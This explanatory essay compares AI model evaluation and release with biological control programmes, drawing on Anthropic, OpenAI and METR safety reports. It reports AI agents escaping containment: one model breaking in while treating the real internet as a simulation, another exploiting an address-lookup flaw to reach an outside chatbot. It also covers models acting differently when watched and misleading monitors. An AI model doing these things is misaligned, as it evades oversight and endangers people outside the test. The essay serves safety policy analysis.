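The *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. It treats this as the crucial and overlooked problem. Future experiments would then reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without constraints. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

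Some evidence suggests that a model's behavior depends on who it thinks is watching. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers. But the model had treated the real internet as a simulation during the break-in, which suggests that a model may also behave worse when it thinks it is in a test. Until somebody measures which effect is larger, a regulator cannot discount an AI test result the way a biologist discounts a starvation test.

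Testers can use records of real work, which should contain fewer of the clues that give an invented scenario away. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes one such test. Before OpenAI lets its staff use a model outside confinement, it replays work records from Codex, its programming assistant, and measures how the model tends to behave. The method works best over short stretches, because testers have to make up what happens next as soon as the model does something that is not in the record.

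### When the test is the release

Australia's rabbit virus escaped from a trial meant to inform the decision on whether to release it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access as standard practice in its cybersecurity tests, as it once did.

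Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision, with no internet access, and ideally inside a second sealed environment. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report. Testers should confirm that each task can be solved, since models often look for other routes when a task is impossible. They should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false.

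Confinement can also fail during training, before formal testing begins. On 20 September an AI agent in training at OpenAI found a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this would have shortened the delay very little unless somebody had also given the order sooner.

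Strict containment makes a test less realistic. Biologists can avoid this problem with an open-field trial, in which they watch an insect in its native range, where it has nowhere new to escape to. AI agents have no native range, so their testers can either build a simulated internet, which the model may recognise, or connect the agent to the real one and accept some risk to people outside the test. When a test needs the real internet, Anthropic plans to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its declared scope. That condition is sensible, but it depends on monitors that the model's reasoning can sometimes mislead.

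### Looking for harm after release

Few biologists check what a biological control agent eats after its release, and until this summer AI developers did not always read their evaluation logs. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It describes evaluations run by outside firms as the largest gap in its monitoring.

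According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has now committed to searching for cases of misbehaviour without waiting for staff to report them, and to investigating failed safeguards even if no one was harmed. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements.

Developers could make a list of incidents much more useful by also publishing how many runs took place, in how many the AI agent had an opportunity to exceed its limits, how many of those runs somebody reviewed, and how many confirmed cases the reviewers found. They could also hide known cases among the logs and measure what share the reviewers find. If reviewers found three-quarters of the hidden cases and 12 real ones, the true number would probably be nearer 16. Nobody can correct the weed record this way, which is why the adjustment based on New Zealand's surveys was so rough.

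This advantage is greatest during testing and shrinks after release. Customers may not want a developer to read their confidential work. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people can run it on their own computers and keep no logs. People may discover harm from those copies by chance, much as they do with harm from weevils.

### The cost of refusing

Regulators held back the starthistle weevil for about ten years while the weed kept spreading, so a rule based only on the risks of release can do harm. Caution also takes time and staff at AI companies. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month, and it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how new safeguards were setting the pace of its work. The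 company had stopped part of its newest model's training for two weeks.

When alarms are very sensitive, people stop believing them. Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. A zero-tolerance rule would produce more false alarms, and perhaps more of these mistakes.

Even so, the argument for accepting risk is weaker for AI models than it was for the weevil. An older model is usually already in use, so a delay only deprives users of the new model's improvements. Suppose another month of testing would lower the chance of a serious incident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the incident would cause $10 billion of damage, the extra month reduces the expected damage by $100 million, and waiting is worthwhile if a month of the new model's improvements is worth less than that.

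As in biological control, the people who estimate the benefits of a release are often the ones who want it. An AI developer also profits from the release, while strangers bear much of the risk. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists a section in the company's own report about the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models. Those benefits are too broad a basis for a decision about one model, since holding that model back would not close the company. It would be more useful to compare releasing the model now, releasing it later with more restrictions, and keeping the old one.

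### Who checks the developers?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, gives the most detailed account of a staged process. It separates research, internal use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The sequence resembles quarantine, field trial and release, but internal use differs from public release in more than scale. Models that staff use can reach the company's source code, internal messages and infrastructure, so a failure at this stage could affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models.

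OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk a system poses. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

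Like a petition to release an insect, a safety case would put the evidence in one place where a reviewer can challenge it. But OpenAI reviews its own decisions, which an internal group may examine and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees. APHIS, by contrast, could refuse to allow the release of the starthistle weevil even though the researchers wanted it and APHIS's own panel recommended it.

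Outside reviewers of AI companies have so far had less power and less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, as ai.rud.is notes. METR's reviewers agreed with "low" as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

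This reassurance weakens with each more capable model. A biologist who called an insect safe because it flew poorly would have to reconsider if someone bred a stronger flier. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

METR has since gained much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October six METR staff began receiving nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, though it can remove confidential details. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is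 speeding up the company's research, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so the companies are, oddly, due to hire their auditors before they have agreed on the standards.

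Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The history of host testing suggests that auditors don't need to wait for those methods. Researchers tested insects for decades before Paynter and colleagues worked out which laboratory scores corresponded to attacks in the field. That work was possible only because the old test results were available to compare with what happened later. AI auditors could leave a similar record, but only if the companies let them publish their evidence as well as their conclusions.
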